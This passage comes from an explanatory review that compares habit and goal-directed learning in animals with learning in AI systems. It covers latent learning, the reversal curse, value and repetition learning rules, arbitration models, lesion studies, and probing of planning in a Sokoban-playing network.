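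By then, psychologists had settled the dispute by accepting both processes. Hull's side had added terms that served much the same purpose as expectations, Tolman had accepted that repetition narrows a map, and neither side could explain the full range of maze results with a single kind of learning. Current theories mostly concern when each process controls behaviour. For example, *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) simulates a rat with both a map and a response learner, weighted by how reliable their recent predictions have been, and reproduces the shift that Packard and McGaugh found.

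### Latent learning in networks

A network's training can include information that the task does not require, just as a rat can pass food it does not want. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks can use such information later. In its simplest example, a network trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer the question of whom Plato taught. It can also answer the question of who taught Aristotle if the original sentence is in its context. Without that sentence, it usually gets the second question wrong, although the fact is in its weights and it can reverse a relation. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

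Lampinen and colleagues built four tests of this kind. They trained new networks for each, so they knew exactly what the training had included. They then compared networks that relied on their weights with networks that also had relevant training records in their context.

| Test | Training | Later task | Weights alone | Relevant record in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Definitions of 4,096 codes and messages written in them | Encode symbols that had appeared only in a code's definition | Close to zero | Very good |
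| Simple reversals | 20,000 facts, 19,800 of them in both directions | Reverse the other 200 | Close to zero | Very good |
| Semantic structure | 11,000 documents about 1,100 entities | Draw conclusions that no document states | Fairly good if associations hint at the answer, worse otherwise | Somewhat better |
| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Reach the other 5 | Poor | Better, but far below the trained objects |

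The codebook test shows the failure most clearly. The network could recite a code's definition from memory, and it could use the definition to encode the crucial symbols when the definition was in its context. But it could almost never apply the definition when it had to recall it from memory. This resembles the habitual rat that knows its pellets are foul but presses anyway.

The maze test is closer to Tolman's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues trained one set of agents by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes and another to imitate optimal routes in 100 mazes. During training, the agents often passed the five objects that were never targets. They also had to reconstruct what they had observed, so they could not ignore these objects. The agents still struggled to reach the objects later, and some of their successes probably came from wandering.

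Learning in the weights therefore looks more like Hull's account, because the network can use what it learned mainly in response to the kind of cue it was trained on. Most of these networks learned by predicting text or copying routes, though, so reward is not the cause. Information in context behaves more like one of Tolman's maps, because the network can use it for a purpose that training never involved.

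The gap that Lampinen and colleagues describe between natural and artificial intelligence in latent learning may be narrower than the comparison with Tolman's rats suggests. The agents were always pursuing one object when they passed others. Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats likewise passed food while seeking water, and they too failed to benefit from having passed it.

Retrieval also has limits. The researchers selected the relevant records for the network, whereas a rat has to find the right memory itself. Irrelevant records did not help. The network also had to be trained to use its context. When training left out examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, performance on the reversal test was only about 12%, even with retrieval. The equivalent figure for codebooks was about 6%.

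*Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports a similar contrast in an agent in a simulated environment. Adding retrieved memories to the context raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with the weights unchanged. Training the same memories into the weights left performance near the baseline.

A language model can sometimes do the retrieval itself. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason in writing before answering. The model could then write relevant facts from its weights into its context and combine them there. On two-step inferences, it did about as well as a model given all the facts in its context. The skill carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning. Reward had taught a general way of using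 knowledge, which we would not expect if it simply stamped in responses.

Strict reversals remained much harder. The reasoning model could propose an answer and check it by recalling the fact in the direction it had learned, but these checks were unreliable, and the model performed well below the one with the facts in context. Part of the difficulty comes from how language models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word. Learning a fact in one direction can give these models usable evidence for the other.

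Replaying experience may also help. *Phasor Agents* (2026) describes a small system that explores a maze without reward, then goes offline and replays what it encountered. When a goal appeared, the system succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% without replay. This is closer to Blodgett's result than what the maze agents achieved, although the system is very different from a large language model.

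In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to have found Tolman's effect in ordinary language models. They had models answer mathematics questions without scoring the answers, trained them on those answers, and only then introduced reward. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score rose from 9.4 to 22.3 in the unrewarded phase. After reward, it reached 41.3, compared with 40.6 for a model that had received reward throughout.

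The parallel with Tolman is weak. The training algorithm had no scores to tell the answers apart, so it gave them all the same positive weight, which made the answers the model already tended to give more likely. The mathematical argument for why this helps assumes that the model already favours better answers. Strengthening responses by repetition is much closer to Spence's later theory of habit than to learning a map.

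## Learning rules that make behaviour insensitive to outcomes

At least three learning rules, or formulas for how one trial changes what the animal does on the next, can leave behaviour insensitive to a change in the outcome's value. In Spence's later theory, a habit grows whenever the response occurs. The other two rules depend on reward. Cached-value learning stores an estimate of how much reward each action brings, while policy-gradient learning uses reward to adjust the tendency to act. To compare the three, suppose that a rat presses a lever for pellets worth 1 each.

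### Cached action values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, use "caching" to mean storing a single number that sums up an action's long-run value. If Q is the stored value of pressing and r is the reward that the rat has just received, each press changes Q like this:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the value. The term r − Q is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the first pellet raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After 20 pellets, Q is about 0.88.

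The experimenter then devalues the pellets away from the lever. Q stays at 0.88 because it is updated only when the rat presses. Q also doesn't record which food produced it, so the rat's knowledge that the pellets are foul doesn't change it.

In the extinction test, presses earn nothing, so Q falls to about 0.47 after six presses. But it falls just as fast in control rats that still like the pellets, so the rule predicts no difference between the groups. If presses instead earn pellets, and a disgusting pellet counts as −1, Q falls to about 0 after six presses. This fits the finding that rats that keep pressing throughout extinction slow down once the food returns.

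Real rats also have to put their heads into the food tray after pressing. The version of the rule for sequences updates the value of pressing towards the stored value of the next step, entering the tray. A rat that finds foul food in the tray therefore immediately lowers the value of entering it, but changes the value of pressing only after pressing again.

### Repetition without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, model habits without any stored value. The habit strength H of an action depends only on how often the animal has taken it in that situation:

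H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H − αH for each alternative

With a learning rate of 0.1, 20 presses again bring the strength H to 0.88, and devaluing the outcome away from the lever again leaves H unchanged. In extinction, however, six unrewarded presses raise H to about 0.94, because under this rule every press increases H, whatever follows it. On its own, this rule can't explain why rats eventually stop pressing.

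Repetition alone also can't explain why animals press a lever in the first place. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that learned only by repetition. It started by choosing left and right at random and kept doing so, never learning the task. Some other process has to select the right action before repetition can strengthen it.

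### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient rule changes the policy directly. Suppose the rat either presses or rests, and let p be the probability that it presses. This probability depends on a preference z, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). After each press, the preference changes like this:

z ← z + α · r · (1 − p)

For a network with many weights θ, the general form is:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more probable in situation s. With a learning rate of 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, the first pellet raises the probability of pressing to 0.62 and the second to 0.71. After 20 pellets it is about 0.95.

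Reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier that controls how far the weights move. The policy's only input is the situation s, so devaluing the outcome away from the lever leaves the probability of pressing at 0.95. In extinction, r is 0, so the update is also 0 and the probability doesn't change however often the rat presses.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline from r, often an estimate of the expected reward, so that a missing pellet counts as worse than expected. Even with a baseline, a nearly certain policy changes slowly because 1 − p is small. If every press gave a reward of −1, with no baseline, it would take more than 20 presses to bring the probability back to 0.5.

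### Recomputing the value from the outcome

Daw and colleagues write the calculation behind model-based control as:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. The calculation assumes that the agent takes the best available action at each later step. It ends at the outcome, which is valued at its current worth. Daw and colleagues call this tree search, because the agent follows branching paths of possible consequences.

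In the lever example, pressing leads to food in the tray, and entering the tray leads to a pellet worth 1. Once the rat learns that pellets are worth 0, the next calculation gives both actions a value of 0, before the rat has pressed again.

| Rule | What the rat stores for pressing | After 20 rewarded presses | After devaluation away from the lever | After 6 more presses without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
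| Cached value | Estimated reward | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Repetition | Habit strength | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | Probability of pressing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model-based | What pressing leads to | Value of 1 | Value of 0 | Value of 0 |

### Why insensitivity should depend on training

None of the three habit-like rules explains why extensively trained rats often ignore devaluation while moderately trained rats respond to it. A cached value is 0.41 after 5 pellets and nearly 1 after 100, but devaluing the pellets away from the lever changes neither value. Cached values alone therefore predict that rats will ignore devaluation after any amount of training, and so do repetition and policy gradients. Daw, Niv and Dayan accordingly call model-free theories an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action in a companion chapter, *Actions, Policies, Values,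 and the Basal Ganglia* (2005).

To explain the effect, a theory needs a second controller that predicts outcomes and a way to determine which controller acts, which researchers call arbitration. There is some evidence for two controllers from brain damage, since damage to either one can leave the other controlling behaviour.

Daw and colleagues base arbitration on uncertainty. In their model, each controller holds a probability distribution over the possible values of an action, and the variance of the distribution measures its uncertainty. The agent uses the value from the controller with the smaller variance. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions much more likely to be chosen.

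The controllers are uncertain for different reasons. Tree search makes full use of each experience, so when a rat finds a pellet in the tray, its estimate for pressing improves immediately. A cached value for pressing improves only after the value of entering the tray has risen and the rat has pressed again. But search adds some error at each step, because a brain with limited time and memory can't follow every branch, while looking up a cached value adds almost none. Both controllers also allow for the task changing over time, so old experience becomes less relevant and neither controller becomes completely certain.

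In simulations with a single lever, tree search gave more certain value estimates than the cache early in training, and devaluation reduced pressing. With more training, the cache's estimates for pressing became more certain than tree search's, and devaluation no longer affected pressing. Tree search's estimates remained more certain for entering the tray, which is only one step from the food, and for pressing when the agent had two actions that earned different foods. With two actions, the agent had less experience of each, which reduces the certainty of the cache's estimates more because the cache learns less from each trial.

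These results match the general pattern in rats, but the cache overtakes tree search for pressing because of the search error, which Daw and colleagues assumed rather than measured. There is also little evidence that entering the tray stays sensitive to the outcome after long training. In the main experiment they cite, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

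The model also differs from Dickinson and Balleine's account of incentive learning. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the devalued food again makes tree search more certain, which helps it control behaviour in place of the cache. If so, rats with a damaged habit system should not need the extra taste, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's account predicts that they still would.

### Arbitration by the cost of time

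Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, start from the fact that planning takes time. A cached value is available at once, whereas an animal that stops to search gives up rewards it could have earned meanwhile. In their model, the agent searches only if the expected benefit exceeds this cost:

VPI > R × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent expects to gain by knowing an action's true value. R is the average reward per second, and τ is the number of seconds the search takes.

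Suppose the cached values are 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B, but B is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. B has a one in two chance of beating A by 0.2, so learning B's true value would increase the expected reward by 0.1. If the search takes two seconds and the animal earns 0.03 per second, searching forgoes 0.06 of reward, so it is worthwhile. After more training, the animal may know that B is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. B can then no longer beat A, so learning more about B would not increase the reward, and the animal acts on its cached values.

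Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40, the agent was still searching, and it immediately became no more likely to press than to do the alternative. After 240, it had long since stopped searching and at first kept pressing. Unrewarded presses then lowered the average reward, so the agent gave up less reward by spending time searching. They also brought the cached values closer together. The agent eventually started searching again and pressed less. The model therefore predicts that a habit can give way to goal-directed control during the extinction test, after a delay.

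Unlike Daw and colleagues' model, it also predicts that when two levers deliver equally attractive foods, searching stays worthwhile even after long training, because the animal can never be sure which lever is better. The choice should become habitual if one food is clearly better. This might explain why Bar Or and Klavir's mice became insensitive to devaluation despite having two levers, provided that the mice preferred one of the rewards.

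Choice times give the model some support. Rats at a junction in a maze often pause and look towards each path before choosing, and they do this less as training continues. In one experiment, people responded slowly while working out which response each symbol required and faster once they knew. They slowed down again when the experimenters reversed the rule. Their movements took the same time throughout, so only the time they spent deciding seems to have changed.

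The model's weakness is that it estimates the benefit of searching entirely from the cached values. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that a verbal instruction can change what the goal-directed system knows without affecting those values. Under the model, a person could therefore hear that an outcome is now worthless and still not stop to think about it. The professor who heads for the closed entrance behaves similarly, but the model makes it harder to explain why people in the coin experiments adjusted quickly to announcements.

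In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) question whether the brain needs an arbitrator, since there is little direct evidence of one. They also object that Keramati and colleagues' model switches abruptly between very slow and very fast choices. In their alternative, preferences for the available actions build up until one reaches a threshold. Habit gives a familiar action a head start, and goals determine how quickly each preference grows.

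A strong habit can put an action so close to the decision threshold that goals have little time to affect the choice. With more time or a weaker habit, goals can shift the choice to a better action. Zhang and colleagues used this model to reproduce the main devaluation results with one and two levers, and the changes in choice time when a rule reverses. Behaviour can therefore become insensitive to outcomes after long training without a separate process that chooses between habitual and goal-directed control, although the model still requires separate learning about habits and goals.

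### Values or repetition

Daw et al. and Keramati et al. treat habits as cached values, whereas Zhang et al. treat them as the product of repetition. Collingwood (2025), in an Oxford thesis, attributes this split to inconsistent definitions. Experimenters define habits as responses that don't depend on reward, but most computational models build them from reward prediction errors.

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues are among those who group cached values with goal-directed control, because both involve estimating future reward (*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*). They note that brain activity related to model-free and model-based learning largely overlaps, mostly in circuits that support goal-directed behaviour. If cached values were habits, we would expect them to depend on the separate habit circuit.

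In one simulation, action A earned a reward half of the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the two actions swapped reward probabilities. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was better, but the habit controller continued to favour A until the agent had been choosing B consistently. The habit controller learns from every action, including those that the goal-directed controller selects, so goal-directed control can create a habit by making the same choice many times.

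Nebe and colleagues found that frequent choices become more habitual, which supports the repetition account. In one of their tasks, they told participants what to choose and gave no external reward. Habits based on frequency had little relation to measures based on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise describes a tendency to repeat choices that doesn't depend directly on past rewards and that weakens goal-directed control.

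Repetition may not work by gradually strengthening a habit, however. *The Law of Recency* reports habitual behaviour without reward and attributes it to people retrieving from memory what they last did in the situation. A single exception could then override the habit, although it might not after hundreds of repetitions. Reward may also still affect habits, even if they can form without it.

### Action prediction errors

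Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, proposes that the brain has separate error signals for goal-directed and habit learning. Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use for signalling, is well known for its role in reward prediction errors. Bogacz suggests that some dopamine cells instead signal the difference between the action an animal takes and its habitual action in that situation. The habit system uses this difference to copy the goal-directed system's choices.

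In this model, both systems can influence the same action, and the more certain one gets more weight. Suppose the habit system favours one press per second and the goal-directed system favours two. If they are equally certain, the animal presses 1.5 times per second. If the habit system's variance shrinks to a quarter of the goal-directed system's, the rate drops to 1.2. Practice can therefore strengthen a habit's influence gradually, without a switch from one controller to the other.

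Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this second signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and had to choose the correct side port to get a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Dopamine there rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but responded very little to reward.

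The dopamine signal behaved much like the error in the repetition rule, which is 1 − H, where H is the habit strength of the action taken. This error is 1 for a new action and falls to 0.12 when habit strength reaches 0.88. As the mice learned, the dopamine response to the movement shrank. The same movement produced a larger response when white noise replaced the familiar tones, as expected if the new sound doesn't predict the movement. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference.

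The researchers then triggered dopamine release in this region while mice were choosing. Over the session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same kind of sound. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, so the extra dopamine is unlikely to have simply acted as a reward. It also didn't push the mouse towards one side on the trial when it was released, so it seems to have affected learning rather than movement.

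Other experiments suggest that this system takes over gradually. Mice with the region destroyed before training learned more slowly and reached lower performance. Briefly silencing cells there in intact mice had no significant effect early in training, but the effect began to grow once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

Greenstreet and colleagues reproduced this with a model that first learns the correct choice from reward prediction errors and then strengthens it through repetition. The reward-based part resembles a policy gradient in that the reward prediction error multiplies the change to the association between sound and action. These reward-based associations fade once rewards become predictable, so the repetition system takes control without an arbitrator.

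This is strong evidence that mice have a learning signal based on actions as well as one based on reward. The evidence that the action-based signal produces habits in the technical sense is weaker, because the experiments did not test whether the mice would keep choosing a port after its reward had lost its value. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), the team was still testing whether habits need action prediction errors. The same brain region also responds to threats, so other researchers interpret its dopamine signal differently.

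*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in 60 people. Participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target on a screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which participants were not told about. Occasionally, participants could choose between two targets, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. The repeating sequence sometimes led to the target that was rewarded less often.

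The researchers measured habit by counting how often each key had followed the previous two. If a person had pressed a key 90 of the 100 times they had just pressed the same two keys, its repetition strength was 0.9. Models that used these counts explained people's choices better than models that learned only from reward. This supports the repetition account, because a key could gain strength even if pressing it rarely earned a reward.

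But the habits were not completely rigid. Even with so little time, people relied on the sequence when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one. The experiment also tested a habit against a known better option, rather than making an outcome worthless after training.

Repetition itself therefore seems to strengthen actions, but this doesn't rule out a role for cached values. Animals usually repeat actions that have been rewarded, so learning from repetition and learning from cached values favour the same actions. Both also predict insensitivity in a devaluation test. Experiments can distinguish them only by separating repetition from reward, and few do this while also testing devaluation.

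### The rules that AI training resembles

Developers commonly use policy gradients to train game-playing agents, such as the CoinRun program, and language models. The closest biological counterpart to these methods is the reward-based part of Greenstreet and colleagues' model. Many policy-gradient algorithms also train a network to estimate future reward, which provides the baseline. This estimate is a cached value, but the finished policy usually doesn't use it to choose actions. Changing the estimate after training would therefore not affect the system's behaviour, whereas a rat that acts on a cached value would behave differently if that value changed.

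The analogy with habit fails when the policy's input during training includes information about outcomes. Suppose half of a language model's training episodes include a notice that the pellets are poisoned, and pressing earns −1 in those episodes and 1 in the others. The policy gradient makes pressing less likely with the notice and more likely without it. The trained policy would then pass a devaluation test in which the experimenter adds the notice, even though reward was never one of its inputs. If the notice had never appeared in training, this training would not have taught the policy to respond to it. Whether a policy-gradient system ignores devaluation therefore depends on what varied during training as well as on the learning rule.

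Policy-gradient training also has no equivalent of arbitration, since the algorithm has no built-in planner that loses control to a habit. More training can still make a policy more certain and slower to change. A policy might be insensitive to devaluation from the start, or become more sensitive as it learns to use information about outcomes.

Imitation training, which includes next-word prediction and fine-tuning on examples, is closer to the repetition rule. If a network gives the actual next word a probability of p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Greenstreet and colleagues found the same kind of error in mice, the difference between the action taken and the action predicted. Some of the simplest language models predict a word by counting which words follow the previous two, just as Wagner and colleagues' method counts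 which key follows the previous two.

Policy-gradient training also comes close to the repetition rule when the algorithm weights every action by the same positive number instead of by its reward, as in the first phase of Xiong and colleagues' experiment.

However, an animal forms a habit by repeating its own actions, whereas imitation training usually copies people's actions. Those people often had goals, and their writing includes many cases of someone abandoning a plan because its outcome is no longer worthwhile. A network that predicts such text well has to learn how actions depend on outcomes. It resembles the habit system in Bogacz's model, which also copies a goal-directed system. But that habit system learns only which action goes with which situation, while a language model can also learn from the reasons people give.

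Imitation also stops strengthening actions when training ends. Each lever press strengthens a rat's habit, even in extinction, but a deployed model with fixed weights can repeat an action without strengthening it in those weights. Earlier actions can still influence the model through its context, which sometimes leads language models to repeat actions that have just failed.

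## Separate circuits in brains and single networks in machines

In rats, habits and goal-directed actions depend on different parts of the brain. A trained AI policy is usually a single network, and training adjusts all its weights together to lower one loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the training favours. If a policy contains anything like a habit system and a goal-directed system, both have to develop in the same network under the same loss.

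### Damage to the striatum

The striatum helps to select actions. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum in some rats and gave others sham surgery, which leaves it intact. All the rats learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. Pairing the sucrose with lithium chloride later made both groups drink less of it, but only the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less in extinction, when pressing no longer delivered sucrose.

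A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which lies closer to the middle of the brain. These rats kept pressing after devaluation, so the first result was not an effect of striatal damage in general. But intact rats also kept pressing after this training, so the experiment couldn't show whether goal-directed action needs the dorsomedial area. In 2005, the same laboratory used training that normally leaves rats goal-directed, and rats with damage towards the back of the dorsomedial striatum did not adjust to devaluation.

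Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation because damage to one area removes habits and spares goal-directed control, while damage to the other does the reverse. Dorsolateral damage makes rats more sensitive to outcomes, which rules out the idea that goal-directed control is simply more demanding and fails first after any brain injury.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) reviews similar evidence for two neighbouring regions at the front of the rat brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. In one of the main experiments, researchers damaged one region or the other before training. Each rat then pressed a lever for one food in one chamber, earning about 500 rewards, and a different lever for another food in a second chamber, earning about 50. Before each extinction test, the rats could eat one of the foods freely for an hour,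 which reduced its value to them.

| Group | Rats analysed | Press with about 50 rewards | Press with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | 10 | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Eating a food beforehand reduced visits to the food tray in every group, so the devaluation had worked even in rats that kept pressing.

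The experiment did not isolate the amount of training. The heavily trained press, unlike the lightly trained one, had first earned food on an interval schedule, which may have helped make it habitual in the intact rats. The schedule can't explain the differences between the groups, though, because all three had the same training. The groups also learned to press at the same rate. Either system therefore seems able to support pressing, which suggests that the two learn at the same time.

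The infralimbic damage came before training, so the result could mean that the rats never formed a habit or that they formed one that could not control their behaviour. The experiment also does not show whether an intact rat with a habit still knows about the outcome.

### Silencing a habit after it has formed

Smith and Graybiel answered that question with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified cells on or off. Rats ran through a T-shaped maze with a different reward at the end of each arm, and a cue told them which arm to choose. The researchers kept training the rats long after they had mastered the task, then paired one reward with illness. When tested afterward, ordinary rats still ran to the devalued reward when the cue directed them there.

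Other rats had their infralimbic cortex silenced only during the runs. They made about half as many runs to the devalued reward. The change appeared within a few trials, after only seconds of silencing, so the rats had little opportunity to learn anything new about the maze and must already have known which reward each arm led to. This result is some of the best evidence for Bouton's view that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it.

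The silencing did not disrupt behaviour in general. Rats still ran to the other reward when cued to, and they still avoided the devalued reward in their home cages. On later days they continued to avoid the devalued arm without any more silencing.

After much more training, the rats apparently formed a second habit of running to the good reward whatever the cue indicated. When the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex again, the rats lost this habit and returned to the old one, running to the devalued reward on cue and drinking it. This behaviour persisted in tests up to 20 days later.

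So the original habit had survived as well, and the rats cannot have stored it in the infralimbic cortex. Smith and Graybiel suggest that this region promotes a recently learned strategy over older ones. The region also seems necessary for a habit to form, because rats remained sensitive to devaluation when it was silenced throughout the extra training.

### How the two systems interact

The brain regions do not divide neatly into a habit system and a goal-directed system. Habits seem to need both the infralimbic cortex and the dorsolateral striatum, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that no direct connection between them is known. Any influence between them probably travels through other regions, such as the amygdala. According to the review, control in an intact animal probably emerges from both systems at once.

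Smith and Graybiel's recordings support this. As rats learned the maze, cells in the dorsolateral striatum became most active at the beginning and end of each run. This pattern appeared while the rats were still avoiding devalued rewards, well before the runs became habitual. It was stronger on runs where the rat did not pause to look both ways, even early in training. The dorsolateral striatum therefore seems to take part in goal-directed runs too, perhaps by grouping separate movements into one unit. A similar pattern appeared in the infralimbic cortex only at about the time the runs became habitual.

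The recordings fit the stimulus-response account of habits less well, because relatively few dorsolateral cells responded to particular combinations of a cue and an action. Such associations could still exist elsewhere or in a form the recordings missed.

Several results also conflict with the idea that the infralimbic cortex only supports habits. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, a thesis from the University of Vermont, describes rats whose response was goal-directed in one context and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex made the goal-directed response habitual. *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) links the region to actions that remain goal-directed after long training. However, *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that damage to either prefrontal region did not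 affect how well rats learned a sequence of actions.

*Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (Barker, Glen and colleagues, 2018) found that infralimbic activity in mice carried information about outcomes during goal-directed pressing but lost it during habitual pressing. Silencing the region at the moment of a habitual press made the mice sensitive again to whether pressing caused the reward. The infralimbic cortex may therefore help determine which learned strategy controls behaviour, depending on the animal's training and context.

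It is also unclear how far this anatomy applies to people, because researchers have not agreed on which region of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex.

### The two-step task

Engineers choose the rule that trains a policy, but they don't usually set aside one part of the policy for habits and another for planning. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues argued that a model-free training rule need not produce a model-free policy. They used a recurrent network, which carries internal activity forward from one step to the next.

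The researchers trained the network with a model-free policy-gradient method on many episodes that rewarded different choices. Unlike most policies, the network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers fixed the weights, but the network still adapted to each new episode through changes in its internal activity. In this process, called meta-reinforcement learning, slow reinforcement learning in the weights produces a second, faster learning process in the activity.

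One of their tests was the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish model-free from model-based choices. In a typical version, option A leads to situation X 80% of the time and to situation Y otherwise, and option B does the reverse. Each situation gives a reward with a probability that changes over time.

Suppose an agent chooses A, which usually leads to X, but this time it lands in Y and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based agent infers that Y is probably good at the moment and switches to B, which leads to Y 80% of the time. If Y currently pays off 90% of the time and X 10%, B earns a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and A with probability 0.26. Wang and colleagues' network behaved like the model-based agent, although it was trained with a model-free rule.

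The objection is that the network may have learned a lookup rule. As long as the options keep leading to the same places, four responses are enough to produce the pattern:

- After a reward in X, choose A.
- After no reward in X, choose B.
- After a reward in Y, choose B.
- After no reward in Y, choose A.

An agent following these rules predicts nothing when it chooses. The last situation and reward act as a cue, and each cue triggers an action, as in a habit. A network can also combine evidence from many trials, so its rule may be more complicated, but that rule could still contain a fixed link from "Y is good" to "choose B".

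Changing where the options lead would help distinguish these possibilities. If B starts leading mostly to X, an agent that predicts outcomes can change its choices once it learns this, whereas the four rules produce wrong choices. But a network that never experienced such a change in training might treat the old arrangement as permanent and fail the test even though it predicts outcomes.

A devaluation test alone can't settle the matter either, because an agent can pass it without planning. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, discuss the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each future situation. Carvalho and colleagues write this quantity as M(s, s̃), the expected number of future visits to s̃ starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The agent can then calculate the value of s by multiplying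 each expected visit by its current reward and adding up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) · R(s̃)

Suppose that turning left in a maze leads to an expected 0.9 visits to a food site with reward R = 10, and to no other reward. The value of turning left is then 9. If the agent learns that the food has spoiled, R falls to 0 and so does the value of turning left, without any search through possible futures. But if someone moves the food site to the other arm, the stored 0.9 is wrong, and the agent has to correct it through new experience. The agent therefore adjusts immediately when an outcome's value changes, but slowly when a different action is needed to produce that outcome. The standard definition of goal-directed action requires sensitivity to both kinds of change.

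### Planning inside a Sokoban network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, cite Wang and colleagues as earlier support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour. Guez's team looked for stronger evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Each level has a new layout, so a memorised sequence of moves is of little use.

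Their network had three recurrent layers, which it ran three times before each move. It had no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. They trained it with a policy gradient algorithm that used an estimate of future reward as its baseline. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty, compared with 84% for a system that used an explicit model of the game to imagine future moves.

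A high score does not show that a network plans, since an ordinary image-processing network without recurrence reached 96%. Guez and colleagues so also measured how quickly their recurrent network learned, how well it handled unfamiliar levels, and whether extra computation before moving helped it. It solved more levels when they showed it the first screen repeatedly before letting it move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% improvement with ten presentations.

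Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that complicated learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour. They say that to plan, an agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to choose what to do.

To look for plans, they trained probes on the internal activity of a similar network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the visible board. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

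The decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence comes from individual examples.

Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the activity at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

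| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

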